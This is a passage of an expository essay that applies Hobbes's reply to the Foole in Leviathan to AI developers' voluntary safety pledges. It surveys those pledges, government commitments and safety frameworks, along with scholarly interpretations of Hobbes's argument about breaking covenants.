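# Hobbes's reply to the Foole and AI developers who break safety promises

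## The Foole's challenge and the promises AI developers made

Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher, published *Leviathan* in 1651, near the end of the English civil wars. The book argues that people who care first about staying alive have good reason to accept a government and obey it. In chapter 15, Hobbes answers an imagined objector, the Foole, who holds that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it benefits the breaker. Hobbes replies that a known breaker cannot count on the allies he needs to survive.

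Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made public safety pledges. In these they say that they will or will not do something in order to limit the risks of their models. Most of the pledges set no penalty for breaking them, and keeping one can take money and time that a rival may not be spending. This raises the Foole's question again, now about companies: whether a company has reason to keep a safety promise if it would gain by dropping it and would not lose anyone whose cooperation it needs.

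That depends on the result, but also on whether the company broke a promise at all, whether anyone refused to deal with it for that reason (exclusion, for short), and whether the company could have expected the outcome when it acted. A breach that turns out well by luck gives the Foole's argument little support, since Hobbes judges an act by what the person could foresee.

### War, laws of nature and covenants

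Hobbes starts his argument in chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, with people who have no government. He argues that they are too nearly equal for anyone to be safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Without a common power to keep them in awe, they live in what he calls war, which is any period in which people know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

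Reason offers a way out through rules that Hobbes calls laws of nature, though they are closer to medical advice than to legislation. In the fourteenth chapter, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, he defines a law of nature as a general rule, found by reason, that forbids a man to do what destroys his life or takes away the means of preserving it. The first law is to seek peace as far as he has hope of getting it, and otherwise to defend himself by any means he can. The second is to give up his natural right to everything, provided that others give up theirs. The proviso matters to Hobbes because a man who gives up his right alone only makes himself prey.

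People give up rights to one another by contract. Sometimes one party delivers his side at once and trusts the other to deliver later, and sometimes both promise for later. Hobbes calls an agreement of this kind, in which at least one party is trusted to perform in the future, a covenant. He attaches several rules to it:

- If neither side has performed and no power exists that could compel them, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. The suspicion has to rest on something new, since a fear that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing.
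- Fear at the time of the promise is no excuse either. A prisoner of war whose captor frees him on a promise of ransom owes the ransom.
- If the promised act becomes impossible, the promiser owes its value, or failing that an honest effort.
- Only two things end the obligation: he performs, or the promisee, the person to whom he made the promise, forgives him.

Hobbes opens chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, with the third law of nature, which is that people perform the covenants they have made. He defines injustice as nothing more than failing to do so. "Nothing is more easily broken then a mans word," he wrote in the chapter before, arguing that people keep their promises because they fear what will follow if they break them.

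### The Foole's challenge

Hobbes introduces his objector with the line "The Foole hath sayd in his heart, there is no such thing as Justice." Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, points out that this paraphrases a Psalm in which the fool says there is no God. Hobbes adds that his Foole has denied God too, so nobody can answer him by pointing to divine punishment, and any reason for keeping a covenant has to come from this life.

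An example shows what the Foole is claiming. Two neighbours, Anna and Ben, both have leaking roofs, and they agree to mend Ben's this weekend and Anna's the next. Anna works for two days and Ben's roof is fixed, so helping her next weekend will do nothing more for his roof. The Foole would tell Ben to help her only if it serves his own interests, perhaps because he will want her help again. Ben cannot say he was afraid Anna would let him down, because she has already done her part. Hobbes picks this kind of case for the dispute, along with cases in which some power can force people to keep their agreements.

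The Foole reasons that each person is responsible for his own survival and contentment, so each may do whatever he thinks will serve them. That includes keeping or breaking a covenant, and breaking one is therefore not against reason when it benefits him. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that others may call a breach unjust, but he asks whether the breach was foolish. If an unjust act can be sensible, he says, then either it was never really unjust or justice does not deserve approval.

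The Foole presses his case hardest where the prize would put the winner beyond the reach of other people's power as well as their blame. In one of his examples, Jupiter overthrew his father Saturn, yet the pagans still believed that Jupiter punished injustice. In another, English law, on Edward Coke's account, let the crown pass to an heir condemned for treason and cancelled the condemnation at the same moment. The Foole concedes that an heir who murders the reigning king may be called unjust, but the heir still gains the kingdom. The modern counterpart would be a developer that expects a lead in AI so large that it will no longer need partners or anyone's good opinion.

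### Joint commitments to governments

Developers have made joint commitments to governments, published their own safety policies, and made promises on single issues, such as computing resources, military uses or the release of a model. The joint commitments are the easiest to compare across companies because all the signatories agreed to the same text.

Seven companies made the first set of promises at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris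 Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

The text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. The companies promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
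3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need in order to run a copy of the model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell when sound or images come from AI;
6. publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model;
7. give priority to research on harms to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

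The commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other best models of mid-2023. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The document names no penalty for breaking the commitments and no body to check whether the companies keep them.

The eight points differ in how clearly a company could break them. A developer that releases a major model without a report has broken point 6, and anyone can check this online. It is much harder to say what would count as failing to "work toward" sharing information or failing to prioritize research. A promise is a poor test of what happens to promise-breakers if nobody can tell when a company has broken it.

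The commitments that companies made around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 go further on the gravest risks. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had sixteen original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Samsung Electronics and Naver (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). Four more signed later.

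Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain what the company would do as a model approached or crossed those thresholds. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risks below the thresholds. This is a pause commitment, a pledge to stop training or releasing a model when adequate safeguards are not in place. It is about as strong as a voluntary promise gets, with the large qualification that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Here too, the text sets no penalty for breaking the promise.

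The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by December the signatories had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of that month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

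Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, observed that it mentions possible future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. In Hobbes's terms, the accord is words without a sword to enforce them, though future laws might provide one.

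### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities call for which safeguards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the core idea as commitment in advance, meaning that a company says how it will respond to a specified danger before it has a model that poses that danger and a commercial reason to release it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September.

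OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, which a model reaches if it gives meaningful help to someone with only a basic technical background in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" level if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

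METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Nine of the policies gave conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Differences in wording affect how easily anyone can later judge whether a company kept its word. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it could leave them unused without clearly breaking a promise.

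At first, developers faced no legal penalties for breaking their frameworks, but that has started to change. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar requirement in New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025. Such laws put something like Hobbes's coercive power behind a framework, though the developer still writes its text.

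### Single promises

Some pledges come from one company and concern one thing. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Google's 2018 AI principles listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue, including weapons. Neither announcement named a penalty for breaking the pledge. Basu reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

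Promises about release can be just as narrow, even when several companies make them together. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Narrow promises are easier for an observer to check, because a share of computing power is a number and a tester either had access before the release date or did not.

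### Breach and revision

A developer breaches a pledge when it fails to do what the pledge currently requires, and revises a pledge when it changes the terms before it has to meet them. Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing a model above a certain threshold without a certain safeguard. The company breaches the pledge if it releases such a model without the safeguard. If it instead raises the threshold a month before the model is ready and then releases it without the safeguard, it has revised the pledge, but the public gets the same model on the same day.

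Many safety pledges allow for changes. The UK and Republic of Korea governments included a sentence in the Seoul text that lets signatories' approaches "evolve" if they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates. There are sensible grounds for this, since the science of testing models is young and a threshold that looked right in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A pledge can also contain an exception, such as a competitor clause that lets a developer relax a safeguard if a rival proceeds without it. A company that relies on such a clause has kept its promise, though the promise was weaker than it may have sounded.

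Ben has no such freedom. If he tells Anna on Wednesday that he has updated his commitment and will now come only in fine weather, he still owes her a weekend's work, because in Hobbes's scheme only Anna can release him. When a company revises a public pledge, it is less clear who has Anna's role, or whether that person accepted from the start that the company could revise it.

A test of Hobbes's reply has to distinguish breaches from revisions. If every revision counted as a breach, the Foole's case would look stronger than it is, because customers who stay with a company after it uses a right it openly reserved have not necessarily overlooked a broken promise. If no revision counted for anything, a developer could never fail, since it could rewrite each pledge just before it fell due. Breaches can also be hidden, and partners will not shun a company for a breach they do not know about, whereas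 the Seoul terms require a developer to make revisions public and give reasons, so investors, staff and governments at least have the chance to react.

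## Hobbes's reply, step by step

Hobbes calls the Foole's reasoning specious and answers it in a single long paragraph. He runs together a description of the case he means, a rule for judging actions and a claim about what allies will put up with, so it helps to separate the steps:

1. The dispute concerns a covenant in which the other party has already performed, or in which some power will make him perform.
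2. Whether an act is reasonable depends on what the person could foresee, and a lucky result does not make it so.
3. In a state of war, nobody can stay alive by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs confederates.
4. A man who breaks his covenant thereby declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so.
5. A confederation that takes in such a man, or keeps him, does so only by mistake.
6. Nobody can reasonably count on other people's mistakes for his own safety.

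Hobbes concludes that breaking a covenant is against reason. Reason requires a man to preserve his life, and a man who breaks a covenant either loses the help he needs to stay alive or keeps it through other people's mistakes, which he had no grounds to expect.

### The case in dispute

Hobbes begins by leaving out promises where neither side has any security that the other will perform. He says these are not covenants, so showing that people may sensibly break them does not support the Foole's case. In his lecture notes *Hobbes IV*, Darwall (2008) points out that the other person's performance is not in doubt in the remaining cases, such as Ben's. Ben could not excuse himself by saying that Anna breaks her promises to other people. Hobbes argues a little later that if her fault is enough to release Ben from the agreement, it should have been enough to stop him from making it.

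It is less clear whether the dispute extends to life without a government. Earlier in the chapter, Hobbes writes that covenants become valid only when there is a civil power that can force people to keep them. Corsa (2011), in *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool*, argues that the reply applies with or without a government, because Hobbes lists the case where one party has already performed separately from the case where such a power exists, and then sets his argument about confederates in a state of war. The prisoner who owes his captor a ransom fits this reading, since no government has power over both of them.

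Hobbes then writes, "And I say it is not against reason." Here "it" means performing the covenant, since he has just asked whether performing goes against a man's reason. A reader could take "it" to mean breaking the covenant, which would have Hobbes agreeing with the Foole. On Hobbes's view, Ben does not act against his own benefit when he spends a weekend on Anna's roof. This claim is modest on its own, since keeping and breaking a promise might both be reasonable. The stronger claim, that breaking a promise is unreasonable, depends on the argument about confederates that follows.

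In the same passage, Hobbes concedes the Foole's own standard by explaining "against reason" as "against the benefit" of the person acting. Corsa takes him to accept that an act is reasonable if the person can reasonably believe it will benefit him. Hobbes and the Foole disagree about whether anyone can reasonably believe a breach will benefit him.

Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, describes the dispute as a game in which one player moves first and the other then decides whether to keep the agreement. Applied to the two roofs, his rankings for the second player are as follows, with 1 as the best outcome:

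| Outcome | Ben's ranking, looking only at this exchange | Ben's ranking, counting exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anna works, Ben does not | 1 | 2 |
| Both work | 2 | 1 |
| Neither works | 3 | 3 |
| Ben works, Anna does not | 4 | 4 |

Once Anna has worked, only the first two outcomes are open to Ben. If he considers only this exchange, he stays at home. Anna expects this, so she will not go first, and both roofs keep leaking. Hobbes changes Ben's ranking by having him consider what other people will do afterwards. If exclusion meant death, as Hobbes thinks it does in a state of war, cheating Anna should rank last, but Ben would still keep his promise either way.

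### Judging an act by what could be foreseen

Hobbes considers a breach foolish even if it happens to pay off, just as it is foolish to walk across a frozen lake during a thaw even if you reach the other side.

Corsa connects this with Hobbes's general view that reasoning is a kind of addition and subtraction. To find out whether an act is good for him, a person adds up its good consequences and subtracts the bad ones, including those that arrive much later. He has to do this before he acts, using what he knows at the time. Darwall draws attention to the word "reckon" because nobody can reckon on consequences he has no way of knowing about.

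The rule limits Hobbes's argument as well as the Foole's. Suppose Ben cheats Anna, and her cousin later happens to become the official who decides on his building permit and turns him down. Ben has suffered for his breach, but he could not have foreseen this, so his bad luck does not show that the breach was unreasonable.

### Confederates and their mistakes

The third premise rests on the rough equality between people that Hobbes describes in chapter 13. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, this equality means that nobody can expect to dominate the rest. People therefore band together, and every member expects the same defence from the group. Someone who would accept that defence and then let the others down endangers them all. The premise depends on limits to one person's power, so it would not apply to someone strong enough to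 do without partners.

The fourth premise is more doubtful. Hobbes starts with a man who openly says he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. He then moves to a man who breaks his covenant and "consequently declareth" the same thing. But a man declares nothing by a breach that nobody notices. He may also break his word in a fit of anger, without having any opinion about when doing so is reasonable. Hobbes admits this later in the chapter, when he says a righteous man does not lose that title through one or a few unjust acts caused by sudden passion or a mistake.

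Some of Hobbes's other laws of nature suggest that confederates should consider more than the breach. In the fifth, he compares a difficult man to a stone that builders throw away because its irregular shape takes up more room than it fills and it is too hard to smooth easily. Corsa, following the Hobbes scholar David Boonin-Vail, infers that a confederation would expel a breaker only if his character was too hard to change. Under the sixth law, people should pardon those who repent and give some assurance about the future. By Hobbes's rules, then, a confederation does not make a mistake when it takes back a repentant breaker who offers good security. The fifth premise of his reply must therefore be about someone who still thinks he may break his word whenever it suits him.

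Even then, Hobbes allows that a society may admit such a man by mistake, whereas in Zenzinger's summary of the reply, confederacies will not admit violators. Hobbes adds that the society's members cannot keep him without seeing the danger they are in. He even says that anyone who does not help to destroy the covenant-breaker holds back only because he does not know what is good for himself.

Partners are ignorant in this sense if they do not know about the breach, or if they know about it but misjudge the danger. But they might also know about it, judge the danger correctly and still decide that they are better off with the breaker than without him. Hobbes does not consider this case in his reply, but his list of what makes a man powerful, in chapter 10, gives a reason to expect it. "Good successe is Power," he writes, because it gives a man a reputation for wisdom or good luck, which makes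 others fear him or rely on him. If a breach makes a man successful, he may therefore gain the allies that Hobbes says he will lose.

### What would refute the reply

One promise-breaker who prospers does not refute Hobbes. He may have been lucky, his partners may not have found out, or they may be making a mistake that will hurt them later. If an AI developer broke a safety pledge in March and raised money from new investors in April, Hobbes's reply would still hold until someone had ruled out these explanations.

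Hobbes's reply would be refuted by a pattern of cases in which partners predictably keep a promise-breaker on, even though they know of the breach and judge their own interest correctly. Hobbes could not put such a predictable outcome down to luck, or put it down to error when the partners had made no mistake.

Suppose Ben never mends Anna's roof and the whole street hears about it. Another neighbour, Clara, still agrees to exchange work with him, because he is the only person nearby who can do lead flashing, but she insists that he do her roof first. Clara knows what Ben did and has protected herself against it, so it is hard to call her decision a mistake. Ben is worse off because he now has to go first and trust her to repay him, but this is much less serious than being cast out to die. If he could predict that someone like Clara would need him, Hobbes has given him little reason to help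 Anna.

To judge whether a partner made a mistake by continuing to deal with a known promise-breaker, we need to know more about her situation, such as whether she had anyone else to turn to and whether the breaker went on to cheat her too. A defender of Hobbes could still insist that Clara's continued dealing is itself proof that she was ignorant of her own good, but then no evidence could ever count against Hobbes's reply.

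### Gaining heaven and gaining a kingdom

The two greatest gains the Foole considers are heaven and a kingdom. For heaven, he starts from a verse about violent men taking the kingdom of heaven by force, which Springborg identifies as coming from Matthew's gospel. He asks why it would be against reason to get it by *unjust* violence, if no harm could come of it. Springborg notes that Hobbes sharpened the question in the later Latin version of *Leviathan* by adding that only the supreme good would come of it.

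Hobbes calls this example frivolous, because the only way to heaven that anyone can imagine is by keeping covenants. He gives no argument for this, and it would not persuade a Foole who denies God. He gives a better argument a few lines later, against people who believe that killing or deposing a ruler they have agreed to obey will earn them a reward after death. He says that nobody has natural knowledge of what happens after death, still less of a reward there for breaking faith. People believe in such a reward because others claim to know of it supernaturally, or to have known someone who knew someone who did. These grounds are too poor for anyone to count on the reward.

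A kingdom is a harder case, because people do sometimes win one by rebellion. Hobbes answers that even a rebel who succeeds should have expected to fail, and that a man who takes a crown by rebellion teaches others to take it the same way.

The story of Jupiter and Saturn illustrates the second answer. Springborg points to the preface of Hobbes's earlier book *De Cive*, where he describes Saturn's reign as a peaceful golden age that ended when Saturn was driven out and people learned that they might lawfully take up arms against kings. She reads the passage on the Foole as aimed at the men who had overthrown and executed Charles I, and she thinks its lesson is that rebellion leads to a spiral of promise-breaking.

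This second answer applies even to a usurper who wins and no longer needs his old allies, because his example has made his throne less safe. But both answers depend on the odds, which vary. A king's eldest son who has the army's support may have good reason to expect success, and he may guard against imitators well enough to die a natural death.

The threat of exclusion has little force in this case because of Hobbes's own political theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a government's legitimacy depends on whether it can protect those who have agreed to obey it, however it came to power. Springborg quotes his remark, from the end of *Leviathan*, that there is hardly a state in the world whose beginnings anyone could justify in conscience. So Hobbes thinks people are right to obey a successful usurper even if they know exactly what he did. Hobbes can still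 say that the usurper had no good reason to expect this when he rebelled, but he can no longer say that the usurper escapes exclusion only because others don't know he broke his promise.

### Secret breaches and single breaches

At the end of his reply, Hobbes describes justice as a rule of reason that forbids a man to do anything destructive to his life, as if every breach were destructive. His premises support this only for someone who depends on other people, when those people will find out about the breach and would do better without him.

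A secret breach is the most obvious exception. In *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, Robson (2015) distinguishes an overt Fool, who announces that he will break covenants when it suits him, from a covert one, who keeps this to himself. The overt Fool is easy to refute, since his announcement can only make cheating less profitable. Robson quotes the philosopher Gregory Kavka's objection to Hobbes's treatment of the covert Fool, which is that a breach can be reasonable if the chance of discovery is small enough and the gain is large enough.

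Hobbes would answer that the covert Fool depends on other people's ignorance, which he cannot count on. The sixth premise is true of many mistakes but false of mistakes that people make regularly. For example, a shopkeeper who has overcharged inattentive customers for ten years has good evidence that the next one will not check the bill.

The premise is more plausible for a habit of secret breach than for a single one. If each breach independently has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, a man who commits twenty has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, chance of being exposed at least once. Robson also gives weight to this rising risk, and he thinks the interesting question is whether a long-term policy of breaking covenants is reasonable. He accepts that Hobbes's argument is weaker against someone with little future to lose, such as a man with three months to live who can cheat on a contract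 unnoticed and spend the money on something that means a great deal to him.

Darwall thinks that Hobbes could accept much of this. On his reading, Hobbes admits that breaking a covenant may sometimes turn out to benefit a person, and denies only that the person could have counted on it. Lovett, in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, writes that the claim that breach is never prudent seems wrong and at odds with Hobbes's other commitments. He is one of several scholars who have looked for a way to repair it. As it stands, the reply gives people who depend on others a good reason not to break their covenants openly, but it does not show that every breach is irrational.

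### Whether the reply makes government unnecessary

If the reply works without a government, it threatens the argument in the rest of *Leviathan* that people need one. The philosopher Jean Hampton set out the problem in 1986, in a passage reprinted in Pomona College's course handout *Hobbes's Laws of Nature* (2010). Alice and Bill agree to exchange her horse for his cow, and Alice has to go first. If Hobbes is right, it will be rational for Bill to hand over the cow once he has the horse. Alice can work this out, so if Bill is rational, it is rational for her to go first. Both then have reason to keep a promise that nobody can enforce, and peaceful trade seems possible in the state of nature. Zenzinger also suggests in a footnote that people rational enough to follow Hobbes's argument might not need a sovereign.

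Hobbes agrees that people who kept their covenants unprompted would not need a government, but he does not believe that a great many people can do this. In chapter 17 (Early Modern Texts' modernised edition), he says that if they could agree to observe justice without a common power over them, we might as well suppose that all mankind could, and then there would be peace without subjection.

Whether he can consistently say this depends on why the state of nature is so violent, which scholars still dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possibilities. People may be too shortsighted to see their long-term interest, or proud and spiteful people may ruin the peace for everyone else. Either explanation would fit the reply, because Alice needs to know both that Bill has his reasons and that he will act on them. Or people may be fully rational but stuck in a situation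 where each does best by acting in a way that, when everyone does it, leaves everyone worse off. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the reply, at least if they are stuck because breaking agreements benefits them.

Hobbes can also say that confederations do not last. According to chapter 17, people without a common power disagree about how to use their combined strength, and when they have no common enemy they make war on one another for their own ends. Fear of exclusion might therefore make Ben keep his word this month without giving anyone security for life. This argument preserves the case for government, but it weakens the reply to the Foole, since expulsion is a smaller threat if the group may soon fall apart anyway.

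Confederates also have to agree that a breach has taken place. Hobbes observes in his sixteenth law of nature that people will argue over whether a man did something and whether it was against the law. Unless they agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, he says, they are as far from peace as ever. He adds in the seventeenth that nobody is fit to judge his own case. Without an arbitrator, Ben can claim that it was too wet to work on Anna's roof, and if half the street believes him, he may never face exclusion. The developers that signed the Seoul commitments have similar room for argument, since they too judge their own cases.

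## How scholars have read the reply

Most scholars who reject Hobbes's reply do so because it does not address secret breaches. Zaitchik wrote in 1982 that the reply's problems are "so astoundingly obvious that one must wonder how Hobbes dared to give it". Robson, who quotes the line, calls this view fairly common.

Kiesselbach (2010) points out in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation* that the Foole already accepts that keeping covenants is normally in his interest. The Foole only adds that breaking one is sensible when he can expect to get away with it.

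In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) illustrates the objection with Plato's story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. In Plato's version, the shepherd kills the king and takes his throne, so everyone soon knows who has the power. Vanderschraaf imagines a more careful shepherd, who robs his neighbours while invisible, never reveals that he owns the ring and keeps his good name. His neighbours might be willing to punish the thief, but they don't know who he is.

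Some scholars have tried to repair the reply by adding a premise. Others think Hobbes was defending a narrower claim than his critics suppose, or that he knew his argument had failed.

### Prudence case by case

The simplest reading relies on Hobbes's explanation that "against reason" means "against the benefit" of the person acting. On this reading, each time Ben has a promise to keep, he should work out whether keeping it will do him more good than breaking it, including effects that are years away. Jean Hampton read Hobbes roughly this way in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). According to Peacock's *Obligation and Advantage in Hobbes' Leviathan* (2010), Hampton concluded that Hobbes's account of human psychology prevents him from advising people to honour a covenant against their own best interests.

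Hampton still needs to explain why people so often fail to cooperate. Zenzinger, in *Critical Notice*, describes her answer, which starts from the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, like the one between Anna and Ben, each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. If the same two people expect to play many times, cooperation can benefit them both. Hampton argues that some people do not realise they are in a repeated game, or cannot work out its long-term benefits, while others think another deal with the same partner is too remote to matter. More prudent people, she argues, also refuse to cooperate because they cannot tell whom they are dealing with.

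Her account suggests that the Foole errs because he is shortsighted. If Ben stays at home, he counts the weekend he has saved and forgets the help he will want next winter.

But a Foole can take a long view and still decide to cheat. Suppose that mending Anna's roof would take Ben £200 worth of work. If he stays at home, there is a 10 per cent chance that his neighbours will find out and refuse him help worth £1,000. His expected loss from cheating is £100, which is less than the £200 of work he avoids. If Hobbes judges each case by its expected benefit, he has to tell Ben to stay at home.

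Hampton also relies on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who found that cooperative strategies did better than others in some situations. Zenzinger notes that Axelrod found they did worse in other situations. For example, suppose three people always cheat, and a fourth cooperates at first and then copies whatever his partner did last. Each of the three exploits him once, and he never gets a chance to make up the loss.

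Peacock instead objects that Hampton treats keeping a covenant as a fresh choice, like the next move in a game. In his view, Hobbes separates the decision to make a covenant from the question of keeping it, because a person who has covenanted is already under an obligation. On this reading, Hobbes distinguishes obligation from advantage but believes that in practice they always coincide. This avoids reducing a promise to a calculation, but the Foole can still ask whether they always do.

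### Rules for avoiding disaster

Gregory Kavka tried to answer the Foole by applying the calculation of self-interest to rules instead of single acts. Worsnip explains in *Hobbes and normative egoism* that someone may choose each act by asking whether it serves his interests, or he may adopt the rules that will serve his interests best if he follows them over time. Both methods can take account of distant effects, but a person who has adopted a rule will sometimes follow it when breaking it would have served him better.

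Kavka reads Hobbes as recommending rules because the stakes are so high. Where disaster is possible, people should stop weighing ordinary gains and losses. Darwall compares this with playing Russian roulette for prizes, using a gun with a great many chambers. Each pull of the trigger is very unlikely to kill the player, and the prize may be large, but it may still be wise to have a rule against playing. Similarly, if Ben would die without help from the people on his street, he should not work out the odds, but should keep his covenants unless keeping one would threaten his life.

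Darwall shows that Kavka's reading would also solve a puzzle in *Leviathan*. Hobbes says that a person who covenants lays down part of his natural right to do whatever he thinks will preserve him. It is hard to see how he could do that if he may reconsider his interests later. On Kavka's reading, he has given up using his own judgement of self-interest to decide whether to keep the covenant.

The difficulty comes when a person is convinced that breaking a particular contract would be best for him, even though he also thinks it best to be someone who never breaks one. Darwall leaves this problem open. Kavka himself considered a looser rule that would allow cheating when the gain is vast and discovery almost impossible, but objected that such chances are rare and that people easily deceive themselves into thinking they have found one. This is good advice for most of us, but on this reasoning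 a good enough judge of his own chances might still do better by cheating.

The argument also requires that breaking a promise could lead to disaster. A company that loses an investor may have to pay more to raise money, which is harmful but not disastrous. Kavka's reasoning would apply more directly to a company that relies on a single, irreplaceable supplier of computing power.

Kavka also distinguishes offensive violations of a rule from defensive ones. A person violates a rule offensively when he takes advantage of people who are complying with it, and defensively when he expects others to violate it and wants to avoid being exploited. Hobbes's laws of nature forbid only the offensive kind. A developer that drops a safeguard because its rivals have none might say it is acting defensively. It would have a better case if the rivals had promised to use the same safeguard and were about to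 break their word.

### Dispositions that other people can partly see

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, thinks that Hobbes needed to change his idea of rationality to say that keeping a covenant can be rational even when it does not benefit the person, as long as being *disposed* to keep covenants does. "But this he never says," Gauthier adds, in a passage that Zenzinger quotes.

Gauthier distinguishes straightforward maximisers, who always do what serves them best, from constrained maximisers, who pass up the gains from cheating when dealing with people they think will do the same. Constrained maximisers do not cooperate with straightforward maximisers. If Ben helps Anna only because he wants her help again, he is still a straightforward maximiser, because he is serving his own long-term interest.

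Gauthier argues that a straightforward maximiser need not do better than a constrained maximiser, even though he can take everything the constrained maximiser takes and cheat as well, because he will get fewer opportunities. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would cooperate only with one another, and nobody would offer a straightforward maximiser a deal he could exploit.

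In real life people can see each other's dispositions only in part, so they make mistakes. A simple example shows how good their judgement has to be. Suppose a person gets 3 if he exploits a partner, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if neither does and 0 if his partner exploits him. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for his own kind. Their average results are:

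- constrained maximiser: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2*rq*

The constrained maximiser does better when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to mistake a cheat for one of their own. If only one person in ten is constrained, they must be more than eleven times as likely. Being trustworthy is therefore an advantage only if people are good at judging one another, and they have to be better at it when trustworthy people are rare.

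Zenzinger describes another problem, which he takes from the philosopher Richmond Campbell. Anna may correctly see on Saturday that Ben is trustworthy, but if she mends his roof, he may have changed by the next Saturday. She can foresee that he would gain from changing, so she does not help him. To avoid this problem, Gauthier needs people to give up the power to change their dispositions. Zenzinger argues on his behalf that if it is rational to choose a disposition, it must be rational to do whatever is necessary to have it. Giving up the power to change may be harder for a company than for a person, since its next chief executive may not share the disposition of the last one.

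Gauthier was proposing what Hobbes ought to have said, but others have found something close to it in the text. Corsa builds on what David Boonin-Vail called the argument from revealed disposition. In this version, Hobbes is mainly warning people not to become unjust, because others will eventually recognise an unjust man and treat him terribly. A bad character is harder to hide than a single secret breach. The argument still depends on discovery, so someone very good at hiding his character could remain a problem for it.

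### Binding oneself in advance

Lovett suggests that Hobbes had a sound idea but did not finish working it out. Lovett reads the reply as Hobbes's claim that it is sometimes prudent to prevent oneself from being fully prudent in the future.

Suppose Ben wants Anna to mend his roof first, but she suspects he will find something better to do next weekend. He could leave his ladder and tools with her until he has done his share. Next weekend he may wish he had not, because without the ladder he cannot take a paying job elsewhere. But he was still sensible to give up that option, because Anna would not have helped him otherwise, and her help leaves him better off.

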